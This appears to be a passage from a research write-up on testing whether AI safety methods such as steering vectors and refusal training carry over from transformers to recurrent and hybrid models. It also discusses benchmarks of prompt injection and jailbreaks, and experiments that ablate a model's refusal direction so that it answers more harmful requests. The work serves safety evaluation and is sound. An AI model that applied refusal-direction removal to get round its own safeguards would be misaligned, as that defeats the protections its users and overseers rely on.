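Suppose that on some hidden scale the vector had the same effect on all three models. Each score would then correspond to a sum of two numbers, one for the model (*T*, *H* or *R*) and one for the strength (*n*, *w* or *s*). The transformer with the weak vector beats the hybrid with the strong one, and the hybrid with no vector beats the recurrent model with the weak one:

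$$T + w > H + s, \qquad H + n > R + w$$

Adding these and cancelling *H* and *w* gives *T* + *n* > *R* + *s*, so the untreated transformer should outscore the strongly steered recurrent model. But the transformer scored 50 and the recurrent model scored 55, so no such scale exists. The argument depends on differences as small as 5 points, and a typical safety test is too small to measure those reliably.

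Even with the right scale, subtraction doesn't remove a recall gap. In the two-step model of recall and obedience, a method that makes a model more obedient by $\Delta o$, without affecting its recall or its behaviour when it has forgotten the rule, produces a gain of

$$g = r\,\Delta o$$

Subtracting the baseline score does not remove the effect of the recall rate *r*, because *r* multiplies the gain. Suppose a method raises obedience to remembered rules from 50 to 90 per cent in both models, and neither model obeys a rule it has forgotten. If the transformer recalls the rule in 98 per cent of cases and the recurrent model in 60 per cent, the transformer's score rises from 49 to 88 per cent and the recurrent model's from 30 to 54. The transformer gains more in percentage points (39 against 24) and in log-odds (2.05 against 1.01), though the method worked equally well on both. Dividing each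 percentage-point gain by the model's recall rate gives the method's effect, 40 points for both.

This correction is only as accurate as the two-step model, and it becomes unreliable when recall is poor. At a recall rate of 10 per cent, it turns a measured gain of 2 ± 3 points into one of 20 ± 30. Even without the correction, comparing gains is imprecise because it combines four scores. With 200 separate prompts for each score and success rates around 50 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between two gains is about ±14 points. Using the same prompts for all four scores usually narrows the interval.

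The untreated score also can't show damage that the method does. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four transformers on ordinary tasks and then asked them harmful questions. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters learned to answer science questions with a single letter. Its accuracy rose from 78.2 to 86.9 per cent, but an automated judge rated 48.7 per cent of its answers to harmful questions as harmful, up from 27.0 per cent before fine-tuning.

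At least part of that rise probably came from meaningless replies rather than a loss of safety. Models trained on this task often answered harmful questions with a single letter as well, and the judge marked many of these replies as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the perplexity of a model's replies alongside its safety score. In a transfer test, researchers should run the harmless skill check with the method switched on as well as off.

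### Adjusting for general capability

Another approach is to adjust safety scores for a general measure of ability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, did this for benchmarks that test AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. They tested up to 22 models and measured capability by averaging standardised scores on two benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA (difficult science questions). To compare two scores, they ranked the models on each, removed the part of each ranking that capability could predict, and checked whether the remaining parts were correlated.

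Capability correlated at 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks. After the adjustment, none of the three safety benchmarks with enough models detectably correlated with success on those tasks. AgentHarm, a benchmark that measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, gave adjusted safety scores that still correlated at 0.72 with safety in a separate jailbreak test. The two tests should agree because both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so this result suggests that the adjustment preserves some of what they are meant to measure.

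MMLU is the wrong benchmark to adjust for when comparing architectures, though. NVIDIA's Mamba-2 model nearly caught up with a transformer on MMLU but still made mistakes on the phone-book test. If researchers adjusted a safety score for MMLU, the recall gap would remain in the result, and they might blame the safety method for it. Wang, Han and colleagues note a similar limit in their own measure, which covers factual knowledge but not planning or tool use.

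A measure of recall should pass the two checks that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes for any ability. Different tests of the ability should agree, and the pattern of agreement should distinguish it from other abilities. For example, a phone-book test and a client-list test should rank models similarly, and a knowledge test should rank them differently.

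Another obstacle is that few recurrent models have had safety training. With seven models, Wang, Han and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and a measure from another safety benchmark, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. An adjustment fitted to half a dozen recurrent models could be just as misleading.

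### Scoring only what the model recalled

Researchers can instead count only the items on which the model demonstrably recalled what it needed. The law firm could do this in three steps:

1. Give the model each file without the steering vector and ask how the list marked the client in question.
2. Keep the files for which it answers correctly.
3. Run the safety test on these files with the vector, and calculate the share on which the model behaves correctly.

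The recall question must be hard to guess. If it has only two possible answers, a model that recalls 60 per cent of the clients will answer correctly for about 80 per cent of the files, and a quarter of those correct answers will be lucky guesses. The firm could put a random code beside each client's name and ask for the code as well.

A bigger problem is selection bias. The files on which a weak model recalls the list aren't a random sample, since they tend to be shorter and simpler, and the model may find it easier to behave correctly on them for other reasons. Suppose the firm has 200 files about confidential clients, half of them short and half long:

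| Files | Transformer recalled | Transformer then declined | Recurrent model recalled | Recurrent model then declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 95 (95%) | 90 | 81 (90%) |
| Long | 100 | 70 (70%) | 20 | 11 (55%) |
| All | 200 | 165 (82.5%) | 110 | 92 (83.6%) |

The recurrent model does worse on both short and long files, but its overall score is slightly higher because most of the files it recalled were short. Someone who looked only at the bottom row would miss a real weakness in how the method works on this model.

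Comparing the models separately on short and long files fixes the problem here, but only because the firm knew length mattered. Files can also differ in ways nobody recorded. Using only the files both models recalled makes the comparison fairer, though easy files are still overrepresented.

The firm can calculate how far the missing files could change the result. If a model recalled a share *q* of the files and behaved correctly on a share $s_c$ of those, its score with perfect recall would lie between

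$$q\,s_c \quad \text{and} \quad q\,s_c + (1 - q)$$

The lower limit assumes that the model would have failed on every file it forgot, and the upper limit assumes that it would have succeeded on all of them. For the recurrent model, the range is 46 to 91 per cent. The transformer's 82.5 per cent lies inside that range, so we can't tell from the overall scores which model obeys better.

Wang, Han and colleagues calculated the same kind of limits for InjecAgent, a benchmark that tests whether an agent follows instructions an attacker has hidden in the text it reads. The official score leaves out invalid outputs, so it has the same selection problem. The table shows the percentage of attacks that two of the transformers resisted.

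| Model | Valid outputs | Valid outputs only | Invalid counted as unsafe | Invalid counted as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 116 of 300 | 31.9 | 12.3 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 253 of 300 | 31.2 | 26.3 | 42.0 |

The two models look equally safe when only valid outputs are counted. If invalid outputs count as unsafe, the larger model looks twice as safe, but if they count as safe, the smaller model looks much safer. Across the models, the share of valid outputs correlated with capability (0.55), so excluding invalid outputs removes more items from weaker models.

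Llama-3.1-8B also had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models compared, at 0.89. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so the model's weakness may have improved its score, although the scores alone can't show this.

The firm should choose the files by checking recall with the vector switched off. Suppose the vector makes the model forget the list in a fifth of the files. Checking recall with the vector on would exclude those files, so the score would not reflect the damage. Checking with it off keeps them in, and they count as failures when the model gives the wrong reply. The firm can then check recall again with the vector on to find out why those files failed.

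A model that answers the recall question correctly may still be unable to use the information in the safety test. With only its attention cache, Qwen3.5-9B could usually name the language it was supposed to write in but almost never wrote in it. Conditional scoring would count that as disobedience, even though part of the model's memory was missing.

### Varying the recall load

If poor recall causes the difference between the models, the difference should shrink as the test demands less recall. Researchers can measure the gain on each architecture at several levels of load and compare the curves:

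$$D(L) = g_{\text{transformer}}(L) - g_{\text{recurrent}}(L)$$

Here *L* is the recall load, such as the number of tokens between a rule and the request it applies to. If only recall differs, *D* should fall to about zero when the rule is right next to the request. If the method fails on the recurrent model, a clear difference should remain even then.

In the following invented example, a method raises the transformer's obedience by 40 points. The last two columns show the recurrent model's gain if the method works equally well on it, and if the method raises its obedience by only 10 points. All gains are in percentage points.

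| Distance to the rule | Transformer's recall | Recurrent model's recall | Transformer's gain | Recurrent gain, only recall differs | Recurrent gain, method fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the request | 100% | 100% | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| 500 tokens | 98% | 90% | 39 | 36 | 9 |
| 2,000 tokens | 96% | 70% | 38 | 28 | 7 |
| 8,000 tokens | 94% | 40% | 38 | 16 | 4 |

At 8,000 tokens, both versions of the recurrent model do much worse than the transformer, and a single test at that length might not distinguish the two versions. When the relevant text is next to the request, the gap with the transformer is zero for one version and 30 points for the other.

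That end of the curve also avoids the scale problem. If the two models have equal scores without the method and equal scores with it, their gains are equal on every scale. Comparing how steeply the curves fall is less safe. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that recall approaches zero after a long enough interval however well people learned the material, so differences between groups must eventually disappear. Similarly, two models that have forgotten the rule will both show zero gain, which isn't evidence that the method works equally well on both.

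Hu and Frank provide the closest experimental support. They found that lower task demands tended to help smaller transformers more than larger ones, but they compared only two levels of demand and didn't test a safety method. The prediction for steering or written rules on recurrent models is therefore an inference.

A method that needs attention to keep a distant rule influential could also produce curves that meet at low load, so such curves don't prove that recall is the cause. On a recurrent model, the method's gain might fall from 40 to 16 points between the nearest and the furthest rule, as in the fifth column of the table, even though the model can still state the rule in 94 per cent of cases. Only the harmless recall check, run at the same distances, would distinguish this method effect from a capability gap.

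The distance between the rule and the request is the cleanest choice of load, provided the text between them is harmless and unrelated. The number of rules also works if exactly one applies to the request, because the extra rules then add only to what the model has to remember.

The number of examples in a prompt is harder to use because the examples are the method. With no examples, the gain is zero on any architecture, so the curves meet whether or not the method works. It's better to keep the examples fixed and vary the amount of unrelated text between them and the request. Monitoring long transcripts has no zero-load version, since the job is to connect events that are far apart. The best a tester can do is put the two events next to each other and check whether the monitor can identify how they are related.

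### Comparing a transferred method with a native one

A method built for a transformer may do badly on a recurrent model because something got lost in the move. To find out, researchers can build the same kind of method directly on the recurrent model, choose the best layer and strength, and calculate how much of its effect the transferred version achieves:

$$\text{share} = \frac{s_{\text{transferred}} - s_0}{s_{\text{native}} - s_0}$$

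where $s_0$ is the untreated score. In the law firm's case, the recurrent model scored 52 without steering and 54 with settings copied from the transformer. If a vector built and tuned on the recurrent model raises the score to 85, the transferred version achieved only 6 per cent of the possible gain. The method works on this architecture, and the problem lies in the transfer.

If the best native vector reaches only 55, the transferred vector's 67 per cent means almost nothing, because it is a gain of 2 points out of a possible 3. The native vector is tested on the same questions and relies on the same memory, so a capability gap limits it too. In that case the firm still has to find out whether recall or the method caused the low score, and should repeat the comparison with the list next to the question.

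Bosco and Srinivasan made this comparison for the direction that controls refusals. They removed either the model's own refusal direction or one mapped from another model, and measured how often the model then answered harmful requests. A higher rate means the direction mattered more for refusing. As a control, they removed a random direction put through the same mapping. The first four columns of numbers are percentages of harmful requests answered, and the last is calculated with the formula above.

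| Direction moved | Nothing removed | Own direction | Moved direction | Random direction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Falcon-Mamba | 10.5 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 9.0 | 0.84 |
| Mistral to Falcon-Mamba | 10.5 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 0.84 |
| Llama to Falcon3-Mamba | 0.0 | 42.0 | 25.5 | 0.0 | 0.61 |
| Falcon-Mamba to Llama | 2.5 | 50.5 | 79.0 | 8.0 | 1.59 |
| Falcon-Mamba to Mistral | 26.5 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 27.0 | 1.43 |
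| Falcon3-Mamba to Llama | 2.5 | 51.5 | 55.5 | 2.5 | 1.08 |

Random directions had little effect, so the results depend on the particular direction. In all three transfers from an SSM to a transformer, the transferred direction had a larger effect than the transformer's own. The effect of a native direction is therefore not an upper limit on the effect a direction can have. Subtracting one average from another is a simple way to estimate a direction, and a better method may exist.

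The transfers to SSMs all fell short in this table, which used a flexible mapping between the models. For Llama to Falcon-Mamba, the shortfall probably came from that mapping rather than from something about SSMs. When Bosco and Srinivasan moved the direction with a pure rotation instead, removing it raised the rate to 44.0 per cent, slightly above the 41.5 per cent for Falcon-Mamba's own direction. The share rose from 0.84 to 1.08 with no change to either model.

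A native version can also perform poorly because the researchers built it badly, as with the refusal direction estimated in Falcon-Mamba's residual stream. A fair native version needs plenty of data and a search over where to intervene as well as how strongly. It then needs a test on new prompts, because the best score among many settings is partly due to luck.

### What each explanation predicts

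None of these comparisons is reliable enough on its own, but their weaknesses differ, so together they can separate the three explanations. The table shows what to expect when only one explanation applies.

| Measurement | Capability gap | Implementation mismatch | Method failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless recall check, without the method | Recurrent model does worse | Both do equally well | Both do equally well |
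| Gain with the rule next to the request | Same on both | Smaller on the recurrent model until retuned | Smaller even after retuning |
| Gain at longer distances | Falls in step with recall | Smaller than recall predicts until retuned | Smaller than recall predicts even after retuning |
| Score on recalled items of similar difficulty | Same on both | Lower until retuned | Lower even after retuning |
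| Native version, tuned on the recurrent model | Works when little recall is needed | Works well | Has little effect even when little recall is needed |

The capability explanation should have to predict the size of a shortfall, because almost any recurrent model will have some recall gap to point to. If the method works equally well on both models, the two-step model implies that

$$g_{\text{recurrent}} = g_{\text{transformer}} \times \frac{r_{\text{recurrent}}}{r_{\text{transformer}}}$$

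In the recall-curve example, the transformer recalled 94 per cent at 8,000 tokens and gained 38 points, while the recurrent model recalled 40 per cent. The recurrent model should therefore gain about 16 points (38 × 40/94). If it gains 16, recall explains the whole difference between the models. If it gains 4, recall explains 22 of the 34 points and something else must explain the other 12. A method that doesn't fit the two-step model would need a different formula, such as the squared estimate for steering vectors from lettered answers.

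Poor recall can't explain the recurrent model's smaller gain if the model passes the harmless check as often as the transformer, its gain is still much smaller when the rule appears next to the request, and the shortfall remains on items that both models recalled. If a native version of the method, tuned over many layers and strengths, also has little effect, a mismatch is unlikely too, and method failure is the best remaining explanation.

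Someone could still suggest that the model lacks another skill, as Codestral-Mamba seemed to lack refusal, but they should say how to measure that skill and what gain to expect once the model has it. If steering still had no effect on Codestral-Mamba after it had learned to refuse, the lack of refusal wouldn't have been the reason steering failed. Without this rule, people could blame every failure on an untested skill, and no result would count against the method.

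Before they see the safety scores, researchers should write down the expected pattern, the recall check and the smallest gain that would count as success. They should also expect cases where both the method and the model's recall contribute to the gap. For example, a recurrent model may gain 25 points and the transformer 40 when the rule is next to the request, and the recurrent model may fall further behind as the distance grows. Researchers would then need to retune or replace the method to address the initial 15-point gap, and improve recall to address the additional loss at longer distances.

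## Changing one part of the architecture and retesting the method

If poor recall is why a safety method does badly on a recurrent model, giving the model better recall should make the method work. Researchers can test this by changing the architecture, instead of comparing two finished models that differ in many ways. The options range from training several architectures from scratch to swapping a single layer.

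### Training both architectures on the same data

Researchers can train a transformer and a recurrent model on the same text and then give both the same safety training. Merrill and colleagues did the pretraining, but not the safety training, with transformers, recurrent models and hybrids of 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They used the same text and optimizer settings for every model, so the training data can't explain any difference between them.

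They still had to choose what else to hold equal, because a Gated DeltaNet layer has more parameters than an attention layer of the same shape. In the small models, they kept the width and the number of layers and heads the same, and let the parameter counts differ. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid, they cut the number of heads from 32 to 30 to stay close to Olmo 3 in size and training speed.

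The learning rate is harder to hold fixed. Recurrent models can need a more precisely tuned learning rate than transformers to learn recall, so a shared rate may favour the transformer, but tuning each model separately means their training is no longer identical. Safety training has the same problem. A reasonable compromise is to try the same range of learning rates on both models and report each model's best result alongside its result at a shared rate.

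Training different architectures on the same data also doesn't give them the same skills. Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's MMLU accuracy with 49 per cent fewer tokens. In a separate test of recall, Merrill and colleagues trained small models to read a list of zeros and ones and report one entry. On lists of 128 entries, the transformer was nearly perfect, while the purely recurrent model was right 68 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

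When the models had to track variables that repeatedly swapped values, the recurrent model was nearly perfect, but the transformer's accuracy dropped quickly as the number of swaps grew. A safety test in which permissions pass between people several times might therefore put the transformer at a disadvantage, though this is an inference.

The differences can be hard to see in an average. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compares the predictions of Olmo 3, a transformer, and Olmo Hybrid one token at a time. The hybrid's advantage was 0.038 nats on content words such as nouns and verbs and 0.024 on function words such as "of". The advantage nearly disappeared on sequences that had already appeared in the text, and the transformer was better at predicting closing brackets. Among 1-billion-parameter models, the transformer and the hybrid both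 beat a purely recurrent model on tokens they could copy from earlier text.

Training models on the same data therefore rules out one explanation for a low safety score, but the capability gap remains. Researchers still need to test recall on harmless material or use one of the interventions below.

Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid are a good pair for testing safety training, but their finished chat versions differ in more than architecture. The last two stages of fine-tuning used identical data, but in an earlier stage the hybrid learned from new reasoning examples and data on calling software functions. Its mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, also used a slightly different selection of text and twice the batch size. Researchers who apply their own refusal training to the two base models avoid the fine-tuning differences but not the mid-training ones.

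### Distilling a transformer into a recurrent model

Distillation is much cheaper than pretraining. A new model, the student, learns to imitate an existing one, the teacher. Bick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers to SSMs*, introduced a procedure called MOHAWK that replaces a transformer's attention with Mamba-2 and keeps most of the rest. It has three stages:

1. *Matrix orientation.* SSM layers give weights to earlier tokens much as attention layers do, so training can bring each student layer's table of weights as close as possible to the teacher's.
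2. *Hidden-state alignment.* Training then brings the output of each student block close to the output of the matching attention block.
3. *Weight transfer and knowledge distillation.* The researchers copy the teacher's remaining weights into the student, including its MLP layers, which process each token separately. They then train the whole student to predict the same next-token probabilities as the teacher.

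In symbols, the three stages minimise

$$\lVert M_T(u) - M_S(u) \rVert_F, \qquad \lVert \text{Block}_T(u) - \text{Block}_S(u) \rVert_2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(T(x), S(x)\big)$$

*T* is the teacher, *S* the student, *M* a layer's table of weights and *x* a text. The input *u* is the output of the teacher's previous layer. In the first two stages, every student layer receives the teacher's activations, so researchers can train all layers in parallel, and a mistake in one doesn't affect the next. The third loss, the cross-entropy, is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

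Bick and colleagues used MOHAWK to convert the 1.3-billion-parameter transformer Phi-1.5 into Phi-Mamba. With 5 billion tokens of training, MOHAWK's third stage alone gave an average of 54.5 per cent on six short benchmarks. Adding hidden-state alignment raised this to 62.3 per cent, and adding matrix orientation raised it to 62.7. Nearly all of the improvement came from aligning the hidden states. Someone who skipped that step could easily mistake a poor conversion for a weakness of state-space models.

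They also distilled Phi-1.5 into another transformer whose attention layers started from scratch. This student scored 64.9 per cent, the same as the original, so Phi-Mamba's loss of about 2 points probably came from the change of architecture rather than from distillation.

Distillation itself can affect results with other models and tasks. In their later work on hybrids, Bick and colleagues distilled a 1-billion-parameter Llama into a pure SSM and into a student that kept all 512 attention heads. On LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, the original scored 60.1 per cent, the student with attention 56.0 and the SSM 50.7. The student with attention lost 4.1 points, so only 5.3 points of the SSM's 9.4-point loss came from replacing attention.

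On the GSM8K maths problems, the student with attention did better than the original, so comparing the SSM only with the original would have understated how much the new architecture reduced performance. A test of a safety method should therefore include the original, a student that keeps attention and a student that doesn't.

### What the student inherits

The Llamba models are a convenient set of recurrent students, but they weren't built to test safety training. In *Llamba*, Bick, Katsch and colleagues (2025) used MOHAWK to convert Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters into these students. All three teachers were "Instruct" versions, which had already learned to refuse many harmful requests. The students received copies of the teachers' MLP layers, input embeddings and output layer. Later in training, they also learned from a 70-billion-parameter Instruct model.

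A Llamba model might therefore refuse harmful requests without any safety training of its own. If researchers gave it refusal training and it then refused well, that behavior could be inherited rather than a result of the training.

Some evidence suggests that copying weights can transfer refusal behavior. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) moved parts of safety-trained transformers into related models and found that MLP weights restored far more refusals than attention weights. In one model family, the MLP weights produced 19, 17 and 27 refusals on three sets of 30 harmful prompts. They could also cause refusals of harmless requests. Both donor and recipient were transformers, so extending the result to an SSM recipient is an inference.

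Conversion can also weaken safety behaviour. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) notes that its converted models may have lost some instruction-following and alignment because their training text resembled pretraining data rather than chat. It describes this as a common shortcoming of existing conversion methods.

A student can inherit refusals from its teacher, so researchers need to measure refusals in the student before they add safety training. To test refusal training, they could distil a base model that never had refusal training, then train the teacher and the student on the same refusals. An inherited tendency to refuse is useful for testing steering, because the steering vector needs some refusal behaviour to strengthen.

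Even then, success on a distilled model is weak evidence about other SSMs. Hidden-state alignment trains the student's layers to match the teacher's activations. A probe or steering vector from the teacher might work on the student only because of this, and fail on an SSM trained on ordinary text, such as Falcon-Mamba.

Conversion can also damage the skill that a test needs. *Stuck on "A"* (2026) reports converting a Qwen3 transformer with 0.6 billion parameters to Kimi Delta Attention. Aligning the layers cut the converted model's prediction loss from 9.48 to 4.13, but its score on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam, stayed at chance level, 25 per cent. The paper calls damage to the answer format "interface injury" and gives a check to distinguish it from lost knowledge. The final model scored 41.8 per cent and learned an assistant persona without forgetting much. Steering vectors built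 from lettered answers would probably have looked useless on the early version.

### Restoring and impairing retrieval

Distillation still replaces nearly all of a model's attention at once. A more targeted experiment aims to raise recall in the recurrent model and lower it in the transformer. Researchers restore attention in the recurrent model's layer responsible for retrieval, and disable the transformer heads that do the same job. After each change, they repeat the harmless recall check, retune the safety method and measure its effect again. The table assumes that the check showed the intended change in recall in both models.

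| Recurrent model with attention restored | Transformer with retrieval impaired | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Method recovers | Method fails | Poor recall caused the original failure |
| Method recovers | Method still works | The restored attention helped in some way other than recall |
| Method still fails | Method fails | The method needs recall, but the recurrent model has another problem too |
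| Method still fails | Method still works | Recall wasn't the cause |

The size of the changes matters as well as their direction. Suppose the law firm's steering vector adds 38 points to the share of correct refusals on a transformer that recalls the client list in 95 per cent of files, and 16 points on a recurrent model that recalls it in 40 per cent. Restoring an attention layer raises the recurrent model's recall to 80 per cent. If recall fully explains the difference, the vector should now add about 32 points to that model's share. Disabling enough of the transformer's attention heads to lower its recall to 40 per cent should reduce its gain to about 16 points.

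If the method recovers on the recurrent model but an equally forgetful transformer still responds to it, the restored layer may have given the vector a better place to act. The firm could check this by steering only the layers it didn't change. If neither model responds, the firm has already shown that the method depends on recall, so the vector is probably also badly placed on the recurrent model. If recall isn't the cause, the firm still has to rule out an implementation mismatch before concluding that the method has failed.

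Disabling retrieval heads also hurts arithmetic and reasoning, and a new attention layer may improve more than recall. For comparison, the firm should therefore also disable the same number of randomly chosen heads in the transformer, and restore attention in a layer of the recurrent model that has little to do with retrieval. If the vector's effect recovers equally well wherever attention is restored, better recall probably isn't the reason.

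It would be better still to change recall without changing attention. Bick and colleagues did this by shrinking the state of the SSM layers in a hybrid that kept 20 attention heads. Dictionary lookup fell from 99.3 per cent at a state size of 64 to 90.0 per cent at 8 and 72.6 per cent at 4, while scores on knowledge tasks hardly changed. If a safety method weakened in step with lookup across these versions, the amount of attention couldn't explain the weakening. Recall-focused training can also raise recall without adding attention.

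In their work on the skill gap, Bick and colleagues ran both halves of the paired experiment on benchmark scores. They put one attention layer back into a distilled SSM, which closed half of its gap on MMLU, and they disabled retrieval heads in a transformer and a hybrid, which lowered both models' scores. They did not test a safety method, and it's unclear whether anyone has run the full experiment on one.

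The closest work on refusals covers only parts of this design. *Localizing Safety Alignment* swaps components and counts refusals, but it compares transformers only with other transformers and studies where refusals are stored rather than recall. Bosco and Srinivasan steered the attention layers and the Mamba layers of Zamba2 separately, but they left the model's retrieval intact.

A restored layer has to work with the rest of the model. In the MMLU experiment it did, because each layer of the SSM had learned to imitate the matching layer of Llama, so the original could be put back directly. Falcon-Mamba has no matching transformer to take a layer from, so researchers would have to train a new attention layer for it. Any improvement might then come from the extra training rather than from attention. They could check by adding a new recurrent layer to a second copy of the model and training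 it for just as long.

### Hybrids with different amounts of attention

Testing a safety method on a series of hybrids with progressively more attention heads can show whether the method improves gradually. Bick and colleagues made such a series from the 1-billion-parameter Llama by keeping different numbers of the heads that matter most for dictionary lookup. The table shows the hybrids' accuracy in per cent. SWDE tests how well a model extracts details from web pages, and the last column is an average over six benchmarks.

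| Attention heads kept | Dictionary lookup | SWDE | GSM8K | Knowledge tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 27.7 | 25.1 | 57 |
| 5 | 90.0 | 66.0 | 30.0 | 56 |
| 10 | 99.0 | 71.1 | 34.4 | 57 |
| 20 | 99.3 | 72.5 | 34.0 | 57 |
| 512 | 99.4 | 75.3 | 35.8 | 58 |

Recall rises sharply with the first five heads and has almost levelled off by ten. If recall limits a safety method, the method's effect should follow the same unusual curve. A method that depends on attention more generally might keep improving well beyond ten heads. If the problem is a badly placed vector, the effect could stay small at every number of heads until somebody moves it.

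Researchers can also use the series to compare the amount of attention with its usefulness. Bick and colleagues also built five models that each kept all 128 heads in a different set of four evenly spaced layers. Their SWDE accuracy ranged from 61.1 to 75.6 per cent. Three of them beat the model with ten selected heads, but the worst, which kept layers 1, 5, 9 and 13, scored 10 points below it. A safety method limited by recall should do better with the ten selected heads than in this worst model, at least when the test resembles SWDE, while a method that needs a lot of attention should do better in the worst model.

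Other conversions show the same split between recall and general ability. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) reports that one ordinary attention layer is enough for near-teacher scores on common-sense questions, but that recall over long contexts needs more. Dictionary prompts are short, so ten heads might not be enough for ten pages of correspondence.

Hybrids trained from scratch inherit nothing from a teacher model. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) covers 72 models with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters, spanning six kinds of recurrent layer and five ratios of recurrent to attention layers. General language modelling performance stayed about the same across the ratios, but recall improved as the share of attention grew, especially once there were fewer than three recurrent layers per attention layer. The paper recommends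 three to six recurrent layers per attention layer to match a transformer's recall.

Its researchers said they would release all 72 models, which would probably be the most useful collection for a graded test. The models are small, though, and anyone using them would have to add the safety training. Merrill and colleagues' small models also cover a wide range, with attention in 0, 12.5, 25, 50 or 100 per cent of layers, but their 7-billion-parameter pair includes no purely recurrent model. NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter models from 2024 include a transformer, two SSMs and a hybrid, but they use Mamba layers instead of the newer recurrent designs.

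### What the experiments cost

Merrill and colleagues estimate the computing needed for training as six operations for every parameter and token:

$$\text{operations} = 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

The table converts this to time on an H100, a common data-centre chip, assuming it sustains 400 trillion operations per second. The distillation figures also include running the teacher, at two operations per parameter per token. Real runs usually take longer, and the figures leave out failed runs and tuning.

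| Experiment | Size | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrain one model like Olmo Hybrid | 7 billion parameters, 6 trillion tokens | 180,000 |
| Pretrain one small model | 1 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | 670 |
| Distil a model like Llamba-8B | 8 billion parameters, 12 billion tokens | 530 |
| Distil a model like Phi-Mamba | 1.5 billion parameters, 3 billion tokens | 24 |
| Add refusal training to a 7-billion-parameter model | 15 million tokens | 0.5 |
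| Disable each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads in turn | 1,000 prompts of 150 tokens per head | 2 |

The figure for Llamba-8B leaves out its second, 70-billion-parameter teacher. Even so, Bick and colleagues trained each Llamba model on a single machine with eight H100s. At the assumed speed, that machine would take about three days to distill Llamba-8B and two and a half years to pretrain a model like Olmo Hybrid.

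A group without the resources for pretraining can therefore do most of these experiments. Training the Olmo pair to refuse in the same way takes little computing time, though training all the weights takes more memory than one H100 usually has. Impairing retrieval in an existing transformer requires no training, so it's probably the best place to start. If a steering vector still works on a transformer that has lost most of its recall, the group has good reason to look for an explanation other than poor recall before spending weeks on distilled hybrids.
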